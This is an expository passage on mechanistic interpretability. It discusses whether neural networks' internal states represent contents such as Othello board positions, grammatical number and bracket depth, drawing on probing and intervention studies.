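Even a very simple map can give the wrong answer. Suppose the umbrella robot has two rain sensors, one at the front and one at the back, whose readings have always matched. A middle unit copies the reading of the front sensor, and the robot picks up its umbrella when that unit is 1. The back sensor isn't connected to the middle unit or the output.

A researcher proposes a simple model in which the back sensor determines whether the robot takes it to be raining, and this determines whether it picks up the umbrella. Each variable corresponds to exactly one part of the robot. If both sensors read 0 and the researcher sets the middle unit to 1, the robot picks up the umbrella. If both read 1 and the researcher sets the unit to 0, the robot leaves the umbrella alone. The model predicts both results and passes every test like these, but so does the correct model,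 which has the front sensor in place of the back one. The two models make different predictions only when the sensors have different readings. If a leaf covers the back sensor in the rain, the wrong model predicts that the robot will leave its umbrella behind, but the robot picks it up.

The wrong model is still incorrect when restricted to cases where the sensors agree. With that restriction, the researcher would never make a false prediction, but the model would still be wrong about which sensor causes the behaviour, and knowing the cause would let someone foresee the effect of the leaf. Limiting the complexity of the map does not help, because no map could be much simpler.

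### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious response to the theorem is to permit only linear maps. Linear maps identified the right formula in the table above, and their scores on the largest Pythia model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this evidence suggestive but say they cannot turn it into a formal justification for the restriction. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task themselves.

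The main drawback is that some networks don't use linear codes. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied the networks mentioned earlier, which store a symbol's position as an order of magnitude. They trained networks of six sizes to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. They then tried to replace individual symbols in a network's memory and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence.

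| Number of activations | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly, no intervention | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear map, one variable per symbol | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear map, one variable per pair of neighbouring symbols | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Replacement by order of magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

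Linear maps fail almost completely on the two smallest networks. But replacing a symbol at the right scale usually changes only that symbol in the output, as we would expect if causal powers track representational content.

Csordás and colleagues call these codes "onions" because the network reads them by peeling off layers. The first symbol is the largest and dominates the total, so the network outputs it. The network then receives that symbol as its next input and removes it from memory, which leaves the second symbol as the largest. This code suits small networks because it needs just 30 directions, one per symbol. A separate direction for every symbol in every position would take about 300, and the second-smallest network has only 64 activations.

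This non-linear map differs greatly from the lookup table in the theorem. The researchers proposed it after noticing that the small networks let in less of each successive symbol. For a network with 64 activations, the map has only 2,176 adjustable numbers, which have to work for trillions of possible sequences. When the researchers removed the learned scaling, accuracy fell from 87% to 21%. A specific hypothesis about the network's code can therefore justify one non-linear map without justifying every other one.

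In the last row of the table, replacement by order of magnitude works on the largest networks, where linear maps also work perfectly, so success with one map doesn't show that the network uses only that code. It is also unclear how common onion codes are. They suit a memory that the network reads in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues found them only in small networks of one type. Some other supposed counterexamples are compatible with linear maps. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can replace both of its coordinates together.

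### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept that, on their definition, a network implements every algorithm that the theorem covers. If the only aim is to control one network on a fixed set of inputs, they see nothing wrong with the complicated mappings, which provide perfect control. But researchers usually want to know what a network will do on inputs they have not tried, or after further training. Geiger and colleagues therefore propose to judge how well a mapping explains a network by whether it helps predict such cases.

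This test exposes some of the spurious maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, even complex maps failed on the untrained Pythia model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one reasonably well. The earlier score of 100% had also come from new sentences, but those sentences contained names used in training.

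However, new inputs do not always expose a wrong mapping. In the experiment with the two formulas, the objects were random lists of numbers, so the test examples contained objects that were not used to fit the maps. The non-linear maps still matched both formulas to both networks. A new case is informative only if the rival explanations predict different results for it, as with the leaf on the back sensor. Nobody can guarantee in advance that they have tried all such cases. A network might contain a switch that has been off in every test so far and would reverse all the network's answers if it were on.

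Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used the proposal to try to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, would answer a question correctly after a change that should not matter. In one task, Llama had to say whether a price lay between two others, and one change replaced the dollar sign with the Turkish lira sign. They first used linear maps to find states in Llama that matched the variables of a simple model on ordinary questions. For each new question, they copied the relevant state into several questions that Llama had already answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as the simple model predicted. If they did not, Llama had probably failed to compute the variable, and its answer to the new question was suspect.

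Each method's score is how often it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. On ordinary price questions, a probe on the last word of the question scored 0.955 and the swapping method scored 0.907. After the change of currency, the probe fell to 0.627 and the swapping method to 0.856. The model's own confidence scored 0.631. Across five tasks with two changes each, the swapping method scored highest in eight of the ten cases.

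The states' effects seem to have mattered more than their location. When the currency changed, the score of a probe trained on the same states that the linear map had found also dropped, from 0.955 to 0.693. This is good evidence that at least some linear mappings capture how a model works on questions beyond those used to find them. It does not show that non-linear maps would have done worse, since Huang and colleagues used only linear ones. They also found states in early layers that had strong and predictable effects but did little to predict whether the final answer would be right, probably because the model computes them easily even when it makes a mistake later.

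Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that researchers should match their claims to the kind of evidence they have. Observing activations supports claims about correlation, and interventions support claims about how an edit affects some measure of behaviour over a set of prompts. Without carefully controlled data, researchers largely cannot verify what the model would have done on a particular prompt under an intervention that nobody performed. By this standard, a high interchange score justifies a claim about prompts like those tested. Extending the claim to other prompts requires an explicit assumption, such as that the two sensors will continue to agree.

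### Settling the content first

A different response is to decide what a network's states represent before looking for a map. Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". On this view, a network runs an algorithm only if its states have the contents of the algorithm's variables, and a lookup table cannot give them those contents.

How much this helps depends on the theory of content. If a state gets its content from its causal role, the theorem provides contents as easily as mappings, because it guarantees a suitable role for every variable in every algorithm. A theory based on what causes a state does better with the two sensors, because only the front sensor affects the middle unit, even though both readings correlate perfectly with it. It has trouble with the lookup table, where each coordinate depends on the whole input and nothing about its causes singles out "the first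 pair matches" as its content.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has proposed that researchers should ascribe a content to a state only if the state is central to how the network generalises to new cases. This condition would exclude the lookup table, which has no entry for a new case until someone works out the answer and adds it. The condition is harder to use to choose between the two formulas, because both predicted the non-linear swaps on new objects. The researchers knew which formula explained the network's success only because they had trained the network to use it.

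## Board positions in a model trained on Othello moves

The rules of a board game determine the position after every move and the legal moves in any position. A researcher can therefore check what a network's internal states represent against the actual position, and work out exactly what effects a state that represents the position should have. Much of the evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict Othello moves without receiving a picture or description of the board.

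### Learning the game from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. It is easy to tell from a list of moves which squares are occupied, but much harder to tell which player holds them, because a disc can change colour many times in one game.

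Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves. Each square had an arbitrary code, and nothing in the input showed which squares were neighbours. After training, the model's most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because a copy trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

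A transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each item in a list, and each layer updates each set using the activations of earlier items. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from these activations whether each square was black, white or empty. For comparison, they also probed an untrained network and a model trained on human championship games. The table shows the lowest error rate in any layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

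| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The non-linear probe might have computed the discs' colours from a record of the moves in the model's activations, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises this concern. The results from an untrained network are evidence against it. That network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, but the non-linear probe did barely better on them than the linear probe. However, training might have made the record of moves easier for the non-linear probe to use. To find out whether the model uses a representation of the board, the researchers had to change that representation.

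### Changing the colour of one disc

The effect of a single disc depends on the discs around it. The table covers only row 2. C2 and G2 are empty, the three squares between them are occupied, and it is black's turn.

| D2 | E2 | F2 | Can black play C2? | Can black play G2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | white | white | no | no |
| black | white | white | no | yes |
| white | black | white | yes | yes |
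| white | white | black | yes | no |
| white | black | black | yes | no |

Turning E2 black makes both moves legal if D2 and F2 are white, but it affects neither move if F2 is already black. An internal state that represents "E2 is black" should therefore have different effects on different boards.

Li and colleagues chose a square and repeatedly adjusted the activations for the latest move until the probe classified it as the opposite colour. They did this in five successive layers, because later layers could otherwise restore the old colour from unedited activations. They guided the adjustments with the probe's output and, unlike in distributed alignment search, did not use the model's predicted moves, so the effects on those moves were a separate test.

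The researchers then compared the legal moves on the edited board with an equally long list of the model's most probable moves, counting each illegal move included and each legal move omitted as an error. Across 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position. Its predictions from before the edit would have averaged 2.68. Because the lists are equally long, each illegal move displaces a legal one and adds two errors, so an average of 0.12 means that the model's list was perfect for at least 94% of the positions.

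Another 1,000 positions could not arise in any legal game. After the first move, for example, the board always has four black discs and one white one, so a board with three black and two white is impossible. The average error on impossible positions was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

Impossible positions help distinguish the tracking claim from mere correlation. Suppose the model had no representation of the board, but had learned which legal moves tend to follow which kinds of game. Its activations would still correlate with the board, since the moves played determine both. An edit towards a possible position might then succeed by producing activations typical of some other game, and with them the legal moves that usually follow it. No game leads to an impossible position, so training could not have linked any moves to it. But the rules determine the legal moves for any arrangement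 of discs, so the represented content still predicts what the model should output, and the output nearly always matched that prediction. The hand-built matching network, by comparison, fits its simple model only in states that some input can produce.

The test rules out learned links between whole positions and lists of moves. But a model with a separate rule for each line of discs could still pass, because an impossible board may consist entirely of lines that are common in real games.

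Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn to see which ones affected the probability of a chosen move. In the model trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. When the move trapped several discs in a row, only the disc next to the new one mattered. This follows from the rules, because if a disc further along changed colour, it would become the end of a shorter line and the move would still be legal.

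### "Mine" instead of "black"

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation when they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. A linear probe for these labels was right for 99.6% of squares in the best layer, compared with 75% for a linear probe for black and white.

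A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. A disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe that detects black from these two numbers would need a sum

am + bt + c

that is positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Adding the two values that should be positive gives 2c. Adding the two that should be negative also gives 2c. No choice of weights can satisfy both requirements, whereas a non-linear probe can easily check whether m and t are equal. The probes' error rates fit this explanation. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 24% of the time, not far from what the linear probes for black and white achieved.

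Editing also became much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations in every layer. This reduced the errors per position from 2.72 without an edit to 0.10. They could also remove a disc by adding the direction for "empty", which produced 0.02 errors per position.

A researcher who used only linear probes to look for black and white pieces would have concluded that the model had no usable representation of the board. When the pieces are instead labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes recover the board almost perfectly. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white are the natural labels for a spectator, but the model always predicts a move for whoever plays next, and the rules treat both players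 alike.

The edits support reading the direction as "mine" rather than "black". Adding the same direction has the effects of a black disc when black is about to move and of a white disc when white is, so its causal powers fit "mine" on every turn but "black" on only half of them. This counts against treating the two descriptions as equivalent, even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other.

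*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes it less likely that the linear probe merely reads off who placed each disc. It compared the probe's accuracy with the accuracy one could get from knowing how the board would look if no disc were ever flipped. The probe's accuracy was 92% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score, so the activations must also contain the results of the flips.

### Fodor's demand for causal powers

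In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT to show that a model's internal states can meet Fodor's conditions for representation. The probes show that its activations carry information about the board, and the edits show that this information affects the output. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about Fodor's further demand that these effects resemble ordinary reasoning. They note that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar in allowing some moves and forbidding others, and they doubt that following such rules is enough for a model of how the physical world works.

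Their caution seems right, but the tracking claim requires only that the state for "E2 is mine" have the effects one would expect from that content, not that the network model the physical world. The edits show that the state has these effects in a large range of positions. The closest parallel in everyday psychology is one belief leading to another, as when someone sees where the discs are and concludes which moves are legal. Nothing in the model corresponds to Fodor's other example, in which a belief combines with a desire to cause an action. The training games consisted of random moves, so training did not favor winning moves.

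*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats the case as strong evidence of an internal model. In its analogy, a listener hears a series of legal moves and then discovers two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. The listener would naturally conclude that whoever called out the moves was using the seeds to keep track of the game. But such a grid could exist without every move depending on it, and researchers have found signs that Othello-GPT has other ways to find legal moves.

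### Many local rules

Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the model first had the whole board right with the layer where it first had all the legal moves right. If the model always derived the moves from the board, the board should come first. From about the middle of the game, the moves often came first, and this became more common towards the end. Near the end, the board is almost full and most empty squares are legal, so a simpler method may be enough to find the legal moves. Edits still worked in the second half of the game, where there were 0.112 errors with them and 1.988 without. The state for a disc therefore still has suitable effects in that half, but this does not show that the model needs it to find a legal move. On the success reading of Fodor's claim, the evidence is weaker late in the game.

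The model also seems to compute the board with many small rules rather than one general procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that earlier researchers found in a single unit: if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then count B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is often right because a disc on A4 may have trapped the discs beside it. It is wrong if the move was legal because it trapped discs along a different line and the discs on B4, C4 and D4 kept their colours, so other rules have to correct it.

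Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by predicting each unit's activation from the board with a short series of yes-or-no questions. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer. They then ablated the units for one line that can make a move legal, such as a diagonal, and compared positions where that line made the move legal with positions where another line did. For squares outside the central region, the move lost at least 99% of its probability in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. The units' effects therefore fit their contents, but in most positions the ablation did not come close to eliminating the move, so the model must also use other mechanisms.

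A transformer with eight layers cannot update the board one move at a time through a 60-move game, as Nanda and colleagues note, because it would need a layer for each move. It has to do much of the work in parallel, and many local rules are a reasonable way to do that. The rule for legal moves is itself local, since a move is legal if it traps a disc in any of eight directions. The patchwork of local rules is therefore compatible with a genuine model of the game, though some people take it as evidence against one. Besides, the tracking claim concerns what a state does once the model has it. Someone may believe it is raining only because they saw open umbrellas, and the belief can still have all its usual effects. The local rules matter more for predicting where the model will fail, because a patchwork may have gaps that a single correct procedure would not.

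### Same board, same moves

Vafa, Chen and colleagues looked for such gaps in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) without examining the networks' internal states. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, the same continuations are legal after both, whereas if they lead to different boards, some continuation is usually legal after only one. They tested whether the predictions of the two models that Li and colleagues had trained followed this pattern. They also replaced some of each model's moves with random legal ones and checked whether the model could finish the game legally.

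| Test | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Treats two routes to the same board alike | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Finds continuations that distinguish two boards | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Completes a legal game, no moves replaced | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Completes a legal game, 10% of moves replaced | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The model trained on random games, whose internal board Nanda and colleagues edited, passes easily. The championship model fails, although non-linear probes correctly identified the state of more than 90% of its squares. The task it learned may partly explain its score of zero. Strong players avoid many legal moves, and players who reach the same board by different routes may have different habits, so predictions of their next moves need not agree. But that does not explain why the model made illegal moves after a few unusual legal ones. A board that a probe can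 recover may be too inaccurate, or have too little influence, to keep the model's moves legal in unfamiliar games.

In the later paper *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the board when they learn something new. They trained several kinds of network on Othello, assigned a random label of 0 or 1 to each board, and trained the networks further on a few lists of moves, each paired with the label of the resulting board. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to any two lists that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards.

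Previous training on Othello did not help the transformer treat the same board alike. It scored 0.70, compared with 0.71 for a network that had not learned Othello first. It also scored lower at distinguishing different boards, at 0.62 compared with 0.84. The networks trained on Othello tended to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

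This result is consistent with those of the edits. The test used new networks, whose most probable move was legal only about 90% of the time. It also trained them further, which changes the weights, so it measured how a network learns rather than what its existing states cause. But the result does raise doubt about how much content the edits justify attributing to the model's states. Someone who believes that most of the discs are black can use that belief to judge who is winning as well as to choose a move. The editing experiments on Othello-GPT measured only its predictions of legal next moves, so they cannot show that the model could use its board representation to count discs or for any other purpose.

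### Different rules and broken rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) extended the edits to games with other rules. They trained single models on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. They found directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" using games of ordinary Othello, then added them while the model processed games of the variant. The predicted moves changed almost as accurately as with directions found in the variant itself.

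This is better evidence for the content than another success in ordinary Othello would be. The fact that C3 is mine has different consequences under different rules, and the same direction has effects that suit whichever rules apply. Chawla and colleagues could also change which game the model treated an ambiguous opening as part of, and so which rules it applied. However, they edited all eight layers at once, at a strength they had not fully optimised, so the experiment does not show where in the network the board representation has its effects. They cite replications of the original Othello finding in other types of network, and similar representations in models trained on chess.

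Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg study whether contents such as "C3 is mine" have parts. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), they treat the square and the state of its disc as separate concepts, combined as Smolensky proposed, instead of using an unrelated direction for each pair of square and state.

Researchers have also begun to look for representations of the rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that linear probes on Othello-GPT can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and can tell whether an illegal move plays on an occupied square, traps no disc, or is out of turn. Cao, Hindupur and Ba have not yet tested whether pushing the activations towards one of these violations would change the model's next move. So far, there is evidence only that a move's illegality can be decoded, whereas for the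 contents of single squares there is also evidence of suitable effects.

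## Grammatical number and bracket depth: information that is present but may be idle

An English verb agrees with its subject in number. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before it. A language model that predicts the verb must therefore retain the number of "keys" after reading "cabinet". If one of its internal states has the content "the subject is plural", that state should make "are" more probable than "is" and should not affect words unrelated to the subject's number.

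A probe can also find information that affects nothing, like the Sunday unit in the umbrella robot. A state that carries such idle information is an exception to the tracking claim, unless Fodor is right that idle states represent nothing. To test whether the information is idle, researchers usually remove it and see what changes.

### Making a model forget

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, set out a procedure for this:

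1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the direction that the probe uses. If θ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the activations x become x − (θ·x)θ.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common answer.
4. Let the model continue from the altered activations, and compare its behaviour with what it did before.

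The repetition is necessary because a network may spread a property over many directions. Removing any direction can do some harm, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

They applied the procedure to the last layer of BERT, which has 768 activations for each word, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The task was easy because the word was visible in the input, and BERT was right 94% of the time with nothing removed. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

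| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
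| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect fairly well where phrases start and end, but removing that information made BERT very slightly better at predicting words. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing the property (p = 0.871). Six points are too few to rule out a correlation, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a property can be decodable without being important. We also can't rank the properties by importance from these figures, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves almost nothing, whichever directions they are.

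Where removing information reduced accuracy, the errors often matched what was removed. When the researchers hid the words and removed information about the twelve parts of speech, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after. We would expect these mistakes from a model that lacks information about which kind of word belongs in each position.

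The result for phrase boundaries depends on the test conditions. With the words hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, whereas random removal lowered it to 57.3%. Removing this information also had a larger effect in the middle layers than in the last one. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, in which case the information in the last layer is left over from that processing.

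### Where BERT uses the subject's number

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that a model cannot solve without grammatical number. They hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia, such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", and checked whether BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". They then removed information about number from one layer at a time, either at the subject or at the position of the hidden verb. The table shows the drop in accuracy as a proportion of all sentences. Layer 0 is the input to the first layer.

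| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number removed at the subject | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Number removed at the verb | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Random removal changed accuracy by at most 0.01 above layer 0, so the falls are not a general effect of tampering.

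A probe can read the noun's number almost perfectly at the noun in every layer. Removing this information there has no effect on the verb from layer 9 onwards, because the model has already used it. At the verb's position, probes find nearly all of the number information by the middle layers, but removing it before layer 9 does almost no harm, presumably because later layers can retrieve it again from other words.

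Information moves between words in a transformer only through *attention*, which gives each position a weighted mixture of information from other positions. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb's position from attending to the subject over a range of layers, and by up to 40 points when they stopped every word from attending to it. Much of the information about number therefore reaches the verb through other words, so looking only at the direct connection would underestimate the subject's influence.

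BERT also uses different directions for noun number and verb number. Removing the verb directions at the noun did no harm, and neither did removing the noun directions at the verb. A single probe trained on both nouns and verbs decoded the number of both perfectly, yet removing its directions at the verb had little effect. So even a perfect probe may have found directions that the model does not use at that position.

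### Turning a singular subject into a plural one

Removing information that a model needs will make the model guess. The tracking claim predicts more specifically that changing the encoded subject number from singular to plural will produce the plural verb. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested this on BERT with sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy".

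They used repeated probing to find up to eight directions for number, then multiplied the activation λ along each one by 1 − α. Setting α = 1 reduces the activation to 0, which removes the information, so accuracy should fall to about 50%. Setting α = 2 reverses the activation to −λ, so the model should choose the wrong verb and accuracy should fall towards zero.

When Hao and Linzen reversed the encoding of number for all words at layer 8, BERT went from 91.7% correct to 84.6% incorrect. These figures are for α = 5, which had the largest effect. This setting moves each activation to the opposite side, at four times its original distance, so the altered states may lie outside the normal range. Smaller values had similar but weaker effects. Changing number on words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT worse at predicting them, whereas the same change along eight random directions multiplied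 its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 52.8. The directions for number therefore seem to carry little else that matters for predicting these words. Hao and Linzen obtained similar results with 25 other versions of BERT, trained from different random starts.

Changing only the subject in layer 8 had a much weaker effect, leaving 57.5% of verbs correct. This was because of sentences like "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where the singular verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. In such sentences, changing the subject alone had no effect, and neither did changing both the subject and "admires". BERT had also distributed the information to other positions. Where the subject was the only clue, changing it alone in any layer up to the sixth brought accuracy close to zero.

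In layers 10 to 12, the directions found at the subject had no effect, even when the researchers changed every word. But when they looked for the directions at the verb's position instead, the same kind of change reduced accuracy in layer 12 to 7.6%. Hao and Linzen point out that their method can never prove that a model does not use a linear code for number, since the search may have missed it.

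Newer work finds the same kind of control in larger models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a component necessary if replacing its activations with their average nearly eliminates the preference for the right verb, and sufficient if swapping them has about the same effect as changing the noun from singular to plural. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) applied related criteria to six language models, from GPT-2 small to one with 32 billion weights, and found a single direction in the late layers of each. It measured how often a model favoured the plural verb more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one, so guessing scores 0.5. Models scored at least 0.91 when only this direction was kept, at most 0.25 when it was removed, and at most 0.10 when it was reversed. Reversing it after "The key next to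 the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

Schiffman had looked for directions that affect "is", "are", "was" and "were", so their effect on those verbs is expected. Reversing the directions also swapped "has" and "have", which is more informative. It remains unclear whether the directions represent "the subject is plural" or "a plural verb comes next". One altered text read "all men is created equal, that they is endowed", with a plural pronoun and singular verbs. This fits the second reading better, although the model may have memorized the pronoun because the sentence is famous.

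Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, try to separate these contents by splitting the activations of Pythia-70m into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features mark plural nouns, some mark plural subjects, and some make a plural verb more likely. More features mark plural nouns than affect the verb, so a probe for number could read information at the noun that the model doesn't use for agreement. One feature seems to mark only plural nouns for people, such as "children". Another helps produce a plural verb only when other words come between the subject and the verb, so a researcher who tested it on "the children play" would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

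Removing the plural features from a plural noun made the model produce singular verbs, but the features for singular nouns had less influence. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks the plural and treats the absence of a mark as singular. They found similar results in two larger models.

Agreement can also be used to test for misrepresentation, which Harding's criteria for content require. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that intervening on a model's encoding of number made its verb agreement more accurate, which suggests that the model had been misrepresenting the number of some subjects.

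### Matching brackets

It is hard to list everything a model might need to choose the next word in English. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, avoided this problem by training small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as `([{}])`. The strings used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Each closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open. After `([{}`, the only permissible closing bracket is `]`, because `[` is the last unclosed bracket.

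The researchers looked for three quantities. The *depth* is the number of brackets still open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this example. The *distance* between two symbols is the number of steps between them in a tree diagram of the nesting. The third is the last unclosed bracket.

All three could be decoded, though not equally well. A linear probe identified the last unclosed bracket without error, even in unusually long or deep strings. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. On long strings, it was 0.18 for both. The distance probe got the order of distances roughly right, but its errors were larger than those from always guessing the average.

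Sharma and colleagues then measured how interventions affected *long-distance accuracy*, the accuracy on brackets that close at least ten positions after they open, which was between 98.2% and 100% beforehand. Removing the direction for depth made no difference in four networks trained on harder versions of the task. The table shows how far accuracy fell when they removed directions for distance from a network with 64 activations per symbol.

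| Directions removed | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the distance probe | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.316 | 0.458 |
| Random | 0.197 | 0.301 | 0.485 | 0.625 | 0.751 |

Removing up to eight of the directions the probe had found had almost no effect, while removing the same number of random directions did considerable damage. A random direction overlaps slightly with everything in the activations, including whatever determines the next bracket, and the probe's directions evidently overlap with that even less.

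Blocking attention had a far greater effect. When a bracket is about to close, the second layer directs at least about 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that one connection reduced long-distance accuracy by 0.967, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 0.014. The researchers concluded that the networks rely on this connection rather than on the decodable directions for depth and distance.

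An experiment in Sharma and colleagues' appendix suggests that the directions that had looked unused help the network find the right bracket. A transformer computes a *query* vector at the current position and a *key* vector at each available position, and it gives more attention to positions whose keys better match the query. Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys instead of from the activations after the second layer. Attention to the matching bracket then fell by 0.78 with eight directions removed, 0.82 with 16 and 0.89 with 32.

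Both results could be true of depth. After `([{}`, the depth is 2, and the last unclosed bracket is `[`, the most recent opening bracket that brought the depth to 2. A network could put the current depth into the query and each opening bracket's depth into its key, so that attention goes to `[`. It could then copy only the kind of bracket, after which it would no longer need the depth. In such a network, removing the depth from the final layer, where the probes read activations, would come too late to matter, but removing it from the query would send attention to the wrong bracket.

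Sharma and colleagues have not shown that their networks use this method. They also do not report the effect of removing random directions from the queries and keys, an important comparison given how much damage random removal did elsewhere. But "unused" can only mean that a particular intervention at a particular place had no effect.

Another result in the appendix suggests that removal was not a very sensitive test. Removing the direction for the last unclosed bracket from the activations had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. The researchers take this to mean that the network uses this information in its attention and not in the activations that follow. But those activations must contain it, because the rest of the network has no other source for choosing the closing bracket. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed an opening bracket to the wrong kind and then restored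 the original activations at the closing position. This always corrected the answer when done after the second layer's attention, but never when done before it. Removing the direction therefore probably left much of the information in place, and the same could be true of depth and distance.

The comparison with attention is also uneven, because blocking a connection stops everything the matching bracket would have contributed. This shows that the network depends on something from that bracket but doesn't identify what.

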